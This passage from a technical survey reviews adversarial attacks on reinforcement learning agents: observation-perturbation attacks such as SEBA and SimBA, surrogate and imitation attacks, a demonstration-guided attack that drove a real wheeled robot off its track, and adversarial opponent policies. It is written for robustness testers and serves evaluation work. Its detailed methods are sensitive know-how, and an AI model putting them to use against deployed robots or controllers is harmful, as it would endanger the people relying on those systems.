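Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report the largest recent test in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 2328 attackers for each combination of training method and task: 600 learned adversaries, 1296 PA-AD attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. Each attacker had different settings and ran for 1000 episodes.

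All the agents had some form of robust training, so the results don't directly replicate the plain PPO figures, but they do cast doubt on the 2021 ranking. Across 24 combinations of method and task, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 13, learned adversaries in 8 and PA-AD in 3. Many of the margins were tiny. For one HalfCheetah agent, returns under the three attacks were 4028, 4037 and 4033. An evaluator therefore can't rely on any one attack to find the worst case.

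The method also takes little compute for small policies. The study's 600 learned adversaries took about 275 CPU-hours in total, or less than half an hour each. At that rate, training 20 against a simulated walker would take about nine hours on one processor core.

Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in the 2020 bound on lost return to 2/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the constant rises from about 19,800 to 20,000, so the bound is about as loose as before.

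*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes another recent attack, which chooses each false observation partly based on earlier ones. The paper reports about 3% more damage than earlier reward-based attacks. As the theory above shows, if the agent has no memory and the attacker sees the full state, the attacker gains nothing in principle from using earlier observations. Any gain in that case must come from easier training, or from history supplying information that a single observation lacks.

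### Why images are harder

At every step, a learned adversary has to choose a change for each of the 21,168 values in an 84-by-84 colour image, whereas the walker's adversary chooses 17 changes.

Trial and error works badly when the adversary has to choose changes to an image's 21,168 values. It tries a random change, observes one reward, and has to work out which values mattered. Most random changes also have almost no effect, because the typical overlap between a random direction and the most harmful one is about 1/√d, where d is the number of values. That is 24% for 17 readings and 0.7% for the image, so the adversary gets very little signal to learn from. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also notes that learned adversaries have difficulty with high-dimensional observations such as video-game images.

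Sun and colleagues showed this on Atari video games. In Pong, their agent scored the maximum of 21 without an attack and 20 against a learned adversary. With the same budget and number of training steps, PA-AD lowered the score to −21, the minimum. In Freeway, the learned adversary left the score at 34, while PA-AD cut it to 9. An evaluator who used only the learned adversary would have concluded that these agents were robust.

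The budget in Pong was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Such an image can't store a change that small, so the attacker would need to alter the pixel values after the software had converted them to decimals.

### Searching again at every step

SimBA and Square, two attacks developed for image classification, require no training. They search for a harmful image each time the agent is about to act.

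SimBA changes the image in one randomly chosen direction, such as a single pixel, and runs the model. If the result is worse for the model, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite change, then moves on to another direction. Square works similarly but changes randomly placed square patches. With a classifier, "worse" means a lower score for the correct label. A controller has no correct label, so the attacker needs another measure, such as how far the action has moved from the one the controller takes on the unaltered image.

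SimBA and Square both start a new search at every step, so they can't plan a sequence of actions. Huang and colleagues counted 400 queries per step for SimBA and 202 for Square, which makes both attacks too slow for most moving robots. But an evaluator can pause a simulator while the search runs.

### How SEBA works

SEBA (Huang et al., CVPR 2026) replaces most of the trial and error with gradients from the attacker's own models. It has three main parts.

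The shadow critic is a network that estimates the agent's future return from a false image s̃ and the agent's action a. It learns from the rewards the agent receives while under attack. For each step, its training target is

y = r + γ · Q(s̃′, a′),

where Q is the critic's own estimate, s̃′ is the next false image, and a′ is the agent's action in response to it. Robust Sarsa's critic assumes that the agent behaves normally after one bad action, but the shadow critic estimates the return if the attack continues.

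The image generator takes the true image and outputs a change to every pixel, clipped to 8 brightness levels. It learns by minimising

Q(s̃, a) − log D(s̃).

The first term rewards images for which the critic predicts low returns. In the second, D is the output of a discriminator, another network that learns to distinguish clean images from false ones. This term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as clean.

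The critic belongs to the attacker, so the attacker can compute the critic's gradients. One calculation shows which way to change each of the 21,168 values, whereas trial and error gives a single reward for all of them. The calculation treats the agent's action as fixed, because tracing how the image changes the action would require the agent's own gradients. The critic therefore has to learn from experience which false images tend to go with low returns.

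The world model predicts the next image and reward from past images and actions. The four imagined steps after each real step give the critic and generator more training data.

Huang and colleagues first train the world model on real steps. They then repeat two stages 20 times:

1. Keep the generator fixed, run the agent on false images, and train the critic.
2. Keep the critic fixed, and train the generator and discriminator.

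Training the generator and critic at the same time is often unstable, because each change to the generator makes the critic's estimates out of date. Alternating between them lets the attacker update the critic before changing the generator further. After training, the attacker needs only the generator, which produces a false image in one pass without querying the agent.

### SEBA's results on five control tasks

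Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on agents that control simulated bodies from images. All the attacks had the same pixel limit, and the figures are averages over 10 random seeds. The action-difference attack and PA-AD are white-box.

| Task | No attack | Action-difference | PA-AD | Learned adversary | Square | SimBA | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 147 | 272 | 183 | 52 | 1.6 |
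| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 324 | 631 | 752 | 69 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 186 | 326 | 258 | 33 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 45 | 593 | 871 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 25 | 332 | 652 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

SEBA produced the lowest return on every task, although on Hopper Stand the return was only 0.07 points lower than under the action-difference attack, far less than the variation between runs. On three of the five tasks, SEBA reduced the return almost to zero, the minimum possible.

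The learned adversary did better here than on Atari, but the agents still kept 32% to 68% of their clean return. The adversary trained for 4 million steps, 25 times as many as SEBA.

SimBA and Square both search at random without gradients, but on Reacher Hard, SimBA cut the return from 871 to 2.7, while Square had no measurable effect. The number of queries probably doesn't explain the difference, since SimBA used only twice as many.

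The action-difference attack was much stronger here than on joint readings, leaving at most 16% of the clean return. A likely reason is that an attacker who can change 21,168 values can move the agent's action almost anywhere. Very large errors in the action may then stop the robot from doing its task, even if the attacker didn't choose them for the harm they do.

PA-AD's results need some caution because Huang and colleagues tested an adapted version, which may have lost the feature that made PA-AD suitable for images. The original uses the agent's gradients to search for a false observation at every step. The adapted version has the same generator design as SEBA, and Huang and colleagues list no queries of the agent during its attack.

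On three Atari games, PA-AD was a stronger attack than SEBA. It reduced the agent's score from 34 to 6 in Freeway, from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 8858 to 443 in Alien, while SEBA reduced the same scores to 10, 3 and 982. The learned adversary lowered them only to 32, 18 and 7400, so SEBA's advantage over trial and error also holds for games with a few discrete actions. PA-AD was the only white-box attack in the comparison that beat SEBA, which did more damage than the critic-based and action-difference attacks on all three games.

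### Which parts of SEBA matter

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of SEBA one at a time. In one version, the critic learned from clean images instead of false ones.

| Task | Full SEBA | No discriminator | Clean-image critic | No world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| Walker Walk | 35.7 | 22.6 | 118.1 | 36.0 |
| Walker Run | 17.1 | 22.4 | 60.3 | 28.0 |
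| Reacher Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Real environment steps | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 800,000 |

Training the critic on false images made the largest difference. When it was trained only on clean images instead, the agents' returns under attack were 3 to 43 times as high. Such a critic has to extrapolate to predict what follows a false image, so its gradients are less useful. Even so, the attack using it left the agents with at most 13% of their clean return and did far more damage than the learned adversary on every task.

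SEBA's discriminator and world model had little effect on how much damage the attack did. A tester who has a fast simulator and doesn't care how the images look could leave both out, which would make the attack considerably simpler to build.

None of these versions removes the shadow critic. The closest test is the learned adversary, which used the same generator design but learned by trial and error. Its much weaker results suggest that the critic's gradients are the main reason for SEBA's success.

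### Counting the queries

At 400 queries per decision step, SimBA would use up SEBA's 800,000 training queries in 2000 steps, or two episodes of 1000 steps. Square would use them up in about 3960 steps. The table shows how the query totals grow with the length of the test, excluding the one evaluation per step that the agent needs to act.

| Attack | 1 episode of 1000 steps | 2 episodes | 50 episodes |
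|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 400,000 | 800,000 | 20 million |
| Square | 202,000 | 404,000 | 10.1 million |
| Learned adversary | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| SEBA | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

SimBA needs 25 times as many queries as SEBA for a 50-episode test, but half as many for a one-episode check. It also doesn't require the tester to train anything.

These totals are for one agent and one successful training run. A tester who compares six agents and trains a separate attacker for each needs 4.8 million queries with SEBA. Trying five settings for each attacker raises this to 24 million. SimBA's total also grows with the number of agents, but SimBA has no training run that can fail.

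On these tasks, returns under SimBA were never more than about 50 points above those under SEBA, while clean returns were above 700. SimBA is therefore a good first attack on an image-based agent if the tester has a simulator that can pause. SEBA is more useful for long tests and for robots that can't wait while the attacker searches.

### What SEBA still requires

SEBA doesn't need the agent's parameters, but it needs an environment to train in and a reward at every step. It also has to overwrite the camera image throughout training, and the agent has to respond to whatever image the attacker provides.

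In a simulator, the reward is easy to get. A real robot's sensor readings don't include a labelled reward, and the developers' formula for it may be secret. The tester can write a substitute, such as forward speed measured by an external camera. The attack will then minimise forward speed, which may not lower the developers' reward or cause the harm that the tester cares about.

SEBA still needs a working environment because it trains its world model on real steps and keeps collecting more of them as training continues, to correct the model's errors. An attacker with recordings but no working environment would have to rely on the world model's predictions about situations the recordings don't contain, such as how the robot moves when it is already falling.

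## Attacks that use no reward signal or no queries

Some attackers lack the reward that SEBA and the learned adversary depend on, and others can't query the agent at all. An attacker without the reward can use recordings of behaviour instead. One who can't query the agent usually builds a surrogate, a model that stands in for it.

### Attacking a stand-in

The attacker builds a substitute policy that should react like the real one, uses the substitute's gradients to compute a false observation, and shows that observation to the real agent. The attack transfers if the two policies react to the false observation similarly. Usually they differ somewhat, so the attack loses some strength.

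A linear policy illustrates this loss. Suppose the agent's torque is a weighted sum of its readings, with weights of equal size but differing signs. An attacker who knows the signs can shift every reading by ε in the direction that raises the torque, and the effects add up. If a surrogate has the right sign for only a share q of the weights, the other shifts lower the torque, which leaves 2q − 1 of the full effect. The attack keeps 80% of its effect when 90% of the signs are right and 40% when 70% are right, and it does no better than random noise when half are right.

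A surrogate can predict the agent's actions perfectly on recorded data and still be wrong about which input changes would alter them. Suppose a walker's torso tilt and hip angle always rise and fall together in the recordings. A policy that uses only the tilt and one that uses only the hip angle can then produce identical actions on every recorded step. If the surrogate uses the tilt and the agent uses the hip angle, an attack computed on the surrogate changes the tilt reading, which has no effect on the agent. Low prediction error on normal data is therefore weak evidence that an attack will transfer.

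### The Snooping attack

Inkawhich, Chen and Li proposed the Snooping attack in 2019 for attackers who can only watch an agent. Zhang and colleagues included its strongest version in their 2021 comparison. They recorded each agent's observations and actions for 100 episodes and trained an "imitator" network to reproduce the actions. At every step, they ran the action-difference attack on the imitator and passed the resulting false observations to the agent. The attack needs no reward signal and no queries. However, the imitator had the same network structure as the agent, and an outsider might not know that structure.

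They also ran the action-difference attack with full access to the same agents, so the comparison shows how much less effective the attack was without that access. The last column of the table gives the drop in return under Snooping divided by the drop under the white-box attack.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference, white-box | Snooping | Share of damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
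| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 2234 | 53% |
| Walker2D | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 2786 | 105% |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 3668 | 51% |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 1637 | 104% |

On HalfCheetah, Snooping was no less effective than the white-box attack and did far more damage than noise. On Hopper, it did no better than noise, but that figure may be a copying error because the paper gives the same mean and standard deviation (2234 ± 1103) for another Hopper agent with a memory. The Walker2D results are weak evidence about transfer because average returns under noise, Snooping and the white-box attack were within about 220 points of each other, while returns varied by around 1000 points between episodes.

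The number of readings doesn't explain the pattern. Hopper has the fewest, 11, yet Snooping's damage still fell by about half there. The learned adversary, which had access to queries and rewards, did more damage than Snooping on all four tasks.

### Substitutes trained without the agent

An attacker with no recordings of the agent can train a substitute policy on the same task and hope that it shares the agent's weaknesses. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses this approach for its black-box tests, with substitutes whose learning algorithms and network designs differ from the target's. The attacker needs a copy of the environment, including its rewards, but never queries the target.

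The attacker first disturbs the substitutes with four existing attacks and random noise, and records 40,000 episodes. A transformer then learns from these episodes which changes reduced the reward most. It chooses each false observation based on recent observations, its own earlier changes and the target's recent actions. The attacker therefore has to see the target's actions during the attack, but not beforehand.

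The table shows scores in three Atari games for agents trained with PPO. FGSM is a simple gradient attack.

| Game | No attack | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, substitute | Temporal attack, white-box | Temporal attack, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 427 | 41 | 130 | 7 | 20 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.6 | 20.3 | −19.9 | −19.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3843 | 469 | 2307 | 418 | 636 |

In Pong, FGSM lost nearly all its effect when it relied on a substitute, while the temporal attack kept 98% of its damage. The paper attributes this to simple gradient attacks overfitting to the substitute. Adding more substitutes made little difference to the temporal attack in Pong and Qbert, so variety among them is probably not why the attack transfers well.

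These figures need some caution because, for three other games, most black-box means in the paper's tables are identical to the white-box ones, which is very unlikely to be a real result. The games also have only a few discrete actions. In simulated robot tasks, returns under the temporal attack were 1.2 to 6.6 times as high with a substitute as with full access. The largest difference in points was on a walking task, where one agent's return was 20 with full access and 108 with a substitute.

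### Turning demonstrations into a reward

The Behavior Imitation Attack is for an attacker who can run the agent but has no reward. Yamabe and colleagues replace the reward with a discriminator D, a network that compares the attacked agent's behaviour with demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. It takes in a true observation s and the agent's action a, and its output is between 0 and 1. Training pushes the output towards 1 for steps taken by the attacked agent and towards 0 for demonstrated steps. The adversary's reward for each step is

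reward = −log D(s, a).

A step that clearly differs from the demonstrations (D = 0.9) receives a reward of 0.1, while one that looks like a demonstration (D = 0.1) receives 2.3. The adversary learns to choose false observations that lead to high rewards, then the discriminator trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. If the agent's behaviour came to match the demonstrations exactly, the discriminator's best output would be 0.5 for every step.

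Ordinary imitation learning adjusts the policy that produces the actions, which requires that policy's gradients. Here the policy is the agent's, and the attacker can't change or inspect it. Yamabe and colleagues prove that the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment, as the learned adversary does. The attacker can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the false observations that bring the agent's behaviour closest to the demonstrations, with the discriminator's output as the reward. The attacker computes gradients only for the adversary and the discriminator.

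In the no-box version, the attacker can't see actions, so the discriminator compares pairs of successive observations instead.

Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on ten Meta-World tasks, each time on an arm that had learned the opposite task. The table gives the percentage of episodes, out of 50, in which the arm did what the attacker wanted. The targeted gradient attack uses the agent's parameters and a policy that already performs the attacker's chosen task. PA-AD uses the agent's gradients and the reward for the chosen task, while the learned adversary uses only that reward.

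| Wanted behaviour | Targeted gradient attack (white-box) | PA-AD (white-box) | Learned adversary | Imitation attack, black-box | Imitation attack, no-box | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 8 | 82 | 100 | 72 | 74 | 0 |
| Open window | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Close drawer | 68 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Open drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close faucet | 0 | 4 | 68 | 68 | 60 | 0 |
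| Open faucet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Press handle | 16 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Pull handle | 6 | 70 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lock door | 4 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| Unlock door | 0 | 62 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 0 |
| Mean | 11 | 39 | 58 | 58 | 55 | 2 |

On average, the attacker did as well with demonstrations as with the true reward, and only three percentage points worse when the agent's actions were hidden. The targeted gradient attack had the most access but did badly. It chooses each false observation separately, and at many steps it could not find one within the budget that produced the intended action. An adversary that plans ahead can lead the arm to the same result through other movements.

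None of the attacks opened the drawer, and few opened the window. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to how much the target behaviour differs from the agent's own. An attack on observations can only produce actions that the agent would take in response to some observation within the attack's limits, so the attacker can't make the arm pull if no such observation would lead the agent to do so.

The attack worked about as well with four demonstration episodes as with 20, though one was too few. The quality of the demonstrations matters more than their number, because the adversary copies whatever it is given. In the window-closing task, demonstrations with an average return of 803 led to an attack with a return of 777, while demonstrations with an average return of 4543 led to one with a return of 3962. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the experiments don't show how well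 the attack works with human demonstrations, which would be less regular.

Imitation can also interfere with behaviour that already suits the attacker. When the goal was to make simulated robots run faster than they were trained to, the learned adversary reached a return of 4023 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3602 for the imitation attack. The learned adversary can leave the robot alone while it is running well, but the imitation attack keeps pushing it toward a different gait.

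The attack mostly fails when the agent observes images. Yamabe and colleagues tested it on agents that had learned to score only moderately in a small maze, and tried to make them score higher. The attack raised the score from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the demonstrator's 0.96, when the agent observed its position as coordinates, but only from 0.37 to 0.48 when it observed the same maze as an image. PA-AD reached 0.92 with images. So if this attack fails against a camera-based robot, that is little evidence that the robot is robust.

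### Learning what is unsafe from safe recordings

Fan and colleagues' demonstration-guided attack uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching simulator, and needs no queries. The recordings contain almost no violations, so the attacker has to work out what a violation looks like and then find false observations that cause one. The attacker does this with three models, all trained before the attack.

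The first is a constraint, a network ĉ that gives each observation a score. Its training pushes the score towards −1 for observations in the safe recordings and towards +1 for observations that the attacker's own policy reaches in the simulator. The network minimises

½ · [mean of (ĉ(o) + 1)² over recordings + mean of (ĉ(o) − 1)² over the attacker's policy].

The attacker's policy trains on the task reward, with a penalty wherever the constraint's score is positive. At first it has no information about the safety rule, so it may cut corners or speed to earn more reward. Places it reaches that are absent from the safe recordings are therefore likely to be forbidden. Fan and colleagues run two rounds. In each, the policy drives for 6,000 steps, the constraint trains on the new observations, and the policy improves under the updated penalty. The finished policy becomes the surrogate. Unlike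 the Snooping imitator, it never trains to copy recorded actions.

The remaining model, f, predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. It trains only on the recordings.

At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ), with every coordinate of δ between −ε and +ε,

where o is the true observation and π̂ is the surrogate. Suppose a car breaks the rule when its sideways position exceeds 6, and it is now at 5.8. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can report 5.6. If the surrogate steers outwards in response, f predicts a position nearer the boundary, and ĉ gives that position a higher score.

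The model f receives the true observation because a false reading doesn't move the car. If f received the false observation, the search could raise the score by making the predicted position look worse, without changing how the car drives.

The search takes 25 small steps along the gradient, which the attacker computes on its own models. The attacker then gives the result to the real agent and repeats the search at the next time step. Like the action-difference attack, this attack looks only one step ahead, but it also estimates which actions are harmful.

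The attack's weak point is that its constraint learns to separate the recordings from the attacker's policy, which may be clumsy rather than unsafe after only 12,000 steps of practice. To check whether the constraint's scores contain any information about safety, Fan and colleagues trained three constraints on shuffled labels and ran each version of the attack with the agent's own gradients. On CarCircle, where a car drives in a circle, the safety cost was 100.7 with the real constraint and 52.8 with the shuffled ones. On DroneRun, the costs were 267.1 and 83.9, respectively. The constraint therefore seems to capture something about safety, at least on these tasks.

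### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested five environments with three budgets each. The attack caused a higher safety cost than every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than both attacks that used the agent's critics. The same-access baselines in the simulations were all forms of random noise, so these results do not show that the attack is stronger than other surrogate attacks.

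The effect of the budget varied greatly between tasks. On CarRun, where a car drives down a corridor under a speed limit, the attack caused 1.88 violations per episode at the smallest budget and 256.62 at the largest. On CarCircle, it already caused 80.60 violations per episode at the smallest budget.

The table compares safety costs at ε = 0.10 under an attack that uses the surrogate and one that uses the agent's own gradients with the same constraint. The surrogate figures are averages over 50 episodes and the others over 20, so small differences may be due to chance.

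| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Attack through the surrogate | Attack through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, the surrogate attack did almost as much damage as the attack that used the agent's own gradients, but on DroneRun it did only about a quarter as much, and uniform noise did about twice as much harm as the surrogate attack. The constraint worked well on DroneRun when the attacker had the agent's gradients, so the surrogate was probably the problem. A tester who ran only the surrogate attack would have greatly underestimated how unsafe that drone could become. Noise takes almost no effort to run, so every test of this kind should include it.

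Fan and colleagues also replaced the constraint with three simpler scores that measure how far an observation is from the recordings. The constraint beat all three in 9 of the 12 conditions outside MetaDrive. The exceptions were the three conditions in which the attack did less harm than noise.

### Recordings of another agent

Recordings of another safe agent typically work about as well for the attacker as recordings of the target. Fan and colleagues tested 11 pairs of agents with three budgets per pair. The attack did more harm than noise in 25 of 33 cases when it used another agent's recordings, and in 19 of 33 when it used the target's own.

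The attack beat noise in 19 of 33 cases, well below the 12 of 15 in the main experiment, which used one agent per environment. The lower rate may be the better guide to how often the attack would beat noise on a new agent.

Part of the reason is that training the constraint sometimes fails, as it did for two CarRun agents when the attacker used those agents' own recordings. When the attacker swapped the recordings, the safety cost at ε = 0.10 rose from 4.9 to 102.4 for one agent and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. A tester should therefore try several sets of recordings before concluding that an agent resists this attack.

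Fan and colleagues also tried degrading the recordings before release by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneCircle, this reduced the attack's damage in 14 of 15 cases, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training a legitimate policy. On DroneRun, it sometimes increased the damage, by up to 25 times. They did not test whether the attack would work with recordings from a different task or from a robot with different dynamics.

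### The test on a real robot

Fan and colleagues also compared attacks with a budget of 0.1 on their small wheeled robot. Mean cost is again the share of a run's 300 steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit, or had already left the track.

| Attack | What it uses | Runs that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
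| Action-difference | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Policy-divergence | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Demonstration-guided | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Critic-based | Agent's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Action-difference | Agent's gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Demonstration-guided | Agent's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

This test is better evidence for the method than the simulations because it includes other surrogate attacks, which the simulations do not. The policy-divergence attack resembles the action-difference attack but compares the policy's whole range of possible actions. These two attacks together forced the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs, compared with 17 of 19 for the demonstration-guided attack. If the attacks were equally strong, a difference that large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand such experiments.

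With the agent's gradients, the action-difference and demonstration-guided attacks were about equally damaging. Without them, the action-difference attack's mean damage fell by 49 percentage points, from 83.9% to 34.7%, while the demonstration-guided attack's fell by about 17. The action-difference attack may have weakened more because the largest change in action depends on details that differ between the surrogate and the agent, while the direction of the track's edge is the same for both. The 17-point drop could easily be due to chance, because there were only five runs with full access.

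The critic-based attack used part of the agent's internals but did less damage than any of the surrogate attacks, because its objective was poor. Within the permitted budget, the critic's estimates hardly changed, and following them mostly made the robot slow down.

Five runs are too few to show that noise is harmless, since a true exit rate as high as 45% could still produce no exits in five runs. Noise at twice the budget also caused no exits in nine runs, which makes the case much stronger. Fan and colleagues did the runs in four sessions over two days and did not alternate the attacks within a session, so changes in battery charge or lighting could have affected some comparisons. However, the demonstration-guided attack had a higher mean cost than the other surrogate attacks in all four comparisons within a single session.

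The result comes from one robot on one track, with a policy trained on that robot. The attacker altered the camera's data after capture rather than changing the scene in front of the camera.

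## Adversaries that act in the same environment

Fan and colleagues' attacker had to break into the robot's software to falsify a reading. A pedestrian, another driver or an opponent in a game can only move their own body, and the agent's sensors report that movement correctly. This is the weakest write access an attacker can have while still affecting what the agent observes. No perturbation budget applies, because every reading is true. Physics limits the attacker instead, so the threat model should specify what body the attacker has, how many bodies it controls and the rules of the encounter.

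### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an adversary can make another agent fail just by moving its own body. An adversarial policy controls an opponent, a bystander or a teammate, and trains to make one particular agent fail. They tested such policies in two-player contests between simulated robots. Another team had trained the target agents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which each agent practises against older versions of its opponent.

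As with the learned adversary that alters observations, the fixed agent becomes part of the attacker's environment. But here the agent receives the true state, and the adversary's action affects only the next state. The adversary observed its own joints and the positions of the agent's joints. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

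Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the agent's own training. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five, so the full effort was 100 million steps, or 7% to 15% of the agent's training. This attacker has very little write access but needs a lot of practice time. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would have to play continuously for eleven and a half days to complete 20 million steps.

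The clearest result comes from the game *You Shall Not Pass*, where a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner toppled without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of the blocker by replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting value. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

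| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner's view masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing an ordinary blocker helps the runner, but against the adversary the runner does far better when it cannot see its opponent. The adversary must therefore win through what the runner observes, not by getting in its way.

The blocker had to learn particular postures that the runner handles badly, because unfamiliar postures alone weren't enough to win often. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, even though random movement produced activity in the runner's network that was almost as unusual as the activity the trained blocker produced.

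The attack was weaker where the rules gave the adversary less freedom. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Adversaries trained against two other agents won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack mostly failed with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling only 15 of the numbers the agent observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

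Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, reran the method and found a smaller effect. Their adversary won 56% of *You Shall Not Pass* games and the ordinary blocker won 38%, a margin of 18 points compared with 39 in the original. The ordinary blocker's win rate also differs from the original, so the two set-ups probably weren't identical. When they hid the runner from both blockers, the ordinary blocker's win rate fell to 1%, but the adversary still won 48%, which suggests that it hardly needed to react to the runner.

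Later methods train stronger adversaries. Bui and colleagues added a network that learns to predict the agent's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. In a penalty shoot-out, this raised the adversary's win rate from 48% to 89%. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng and Ma, 2023) instead rewards the adversary for exploring, for example by reaching new states. This should help most when the only other reward arrives at the end of a game, because an adversary that never wins has little to learn from.

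### Opponents with a partial view

A real opponent often can't see everything. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested attackers with restricted views in simple two-dimensional chases. The agents under test are a team of predators, and the attacker controls faster prey. The attacker knows how many predators there are, but sensor faults, distance or a forest may keep it from seeing some of them.

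SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators, and the prey switch between these policies during the chase. Some policies get very little training data. With three predators, each visible 75% of the time, the prey see two or three of them in 84% of steps and none in only 1.6%. SUB-PLAY therefore copies some experience between neighbouring cases, with more going to the rarer ones.

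The table shows results for three predators and two prey when each predator is hidden 25% of the time. "Undivided adversary" is Gleave and colleagues' approach, adapted to teams.

| Prey | Episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 90% | 12.6 |
| Trained by self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Undivided adversary | 78% | 7.8 |
| SUB-PLAY, separate policies only | 83% | 8.4 |
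| SUB-PLAY, complete | 58% | 3.1 |

Splitting the task without sharing experience did slightly worse than not splitting it. Across all tests, the complete method cut a combined score for catches and collisions to 52–59% of its value against the simple prey. Training took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

These figures are less clear evidence of a flaw in the predators. The simple prey move in a straight line until they hit something, and the self-play prey were caught even more often, so neither is a competent opponent. The SUB-PLAY prey fled to the edge of the map at full speed, which may just be good play for the faster side. They also hardly needed to see the predators, since the catch rate was 63% when the prey had a full view and 64% when they had none.

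Ma and colleagues ran the SUB-PLAY prey against rule-based predators, which caught them slightly more often than they caught the simple prey (31% against 26% in the setting above). This test can't settle whether the SUB-PLAY prey had learned to evade in general or only to exploit the trained predators. The higher catch rate might suggest the latter, but the rule-based predators are poor hunters, since they catch even the simple prey in only about a quarter of episodes.

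### Bystanders and teammates

An attacker can use bystanders, such as other cars on the road, instead of the target agents' opponents. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such bystanders in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The bystanders see only their surroundings and have no access to the target agents' rewards. After each episode, the attacker learns whether the target agents succeeded. A network then estimates how much each step contributed to that outcome by learning step rewards that add up to it.

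On a simulated highway with three agents and three hostile cars, the agents' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one agent, it fell from 72% to 28%. These numbers are hard to interpret because a car that stops across the lane would make any driver fail. Gleave and colleagues chose contests with a winner and a loser partly because even the best possible policy can be exploited in a cooperative task like driving. Peng and colleagues' main results compare the attack with no attack, so they don't show how much harm three careless drivers would do.

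Attacks can also come from inside a team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a hostile teammate to mislead the others, and they report the first successful attack on a real robot swarm. But Peng and colleagues found that making one team member act at random can be enough to raise the failure rate severely. A tester should therefore repeat the test with a random teammate in place of the hostile one, and count only the additional damage the hostile one causes.

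### Attacks on teams with less information

Other attacks on teams falsify observations. This takes more write access than controlling an agent's movements, but some of these attacks need much less information.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdapAM, an attack that falsifies the observations of one agent at a time. Like the Snooping attack, AdapAM computes each false observation using models that imitate recorded behaviour. A separate policy learns which agent to mislead at each step and which action to steer it towards. This policy also trains on the state of the whole environment and the team's reward, although the paper describes the attacker as seeing only observations and actions.

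The table gives the team's win rate in two StarCraft battles and two football scenarios. The hostile teammate is Li, Guo and colleagues' attack.

| Task | No attack | Random changes to every agent | Hostile teammate | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 100% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
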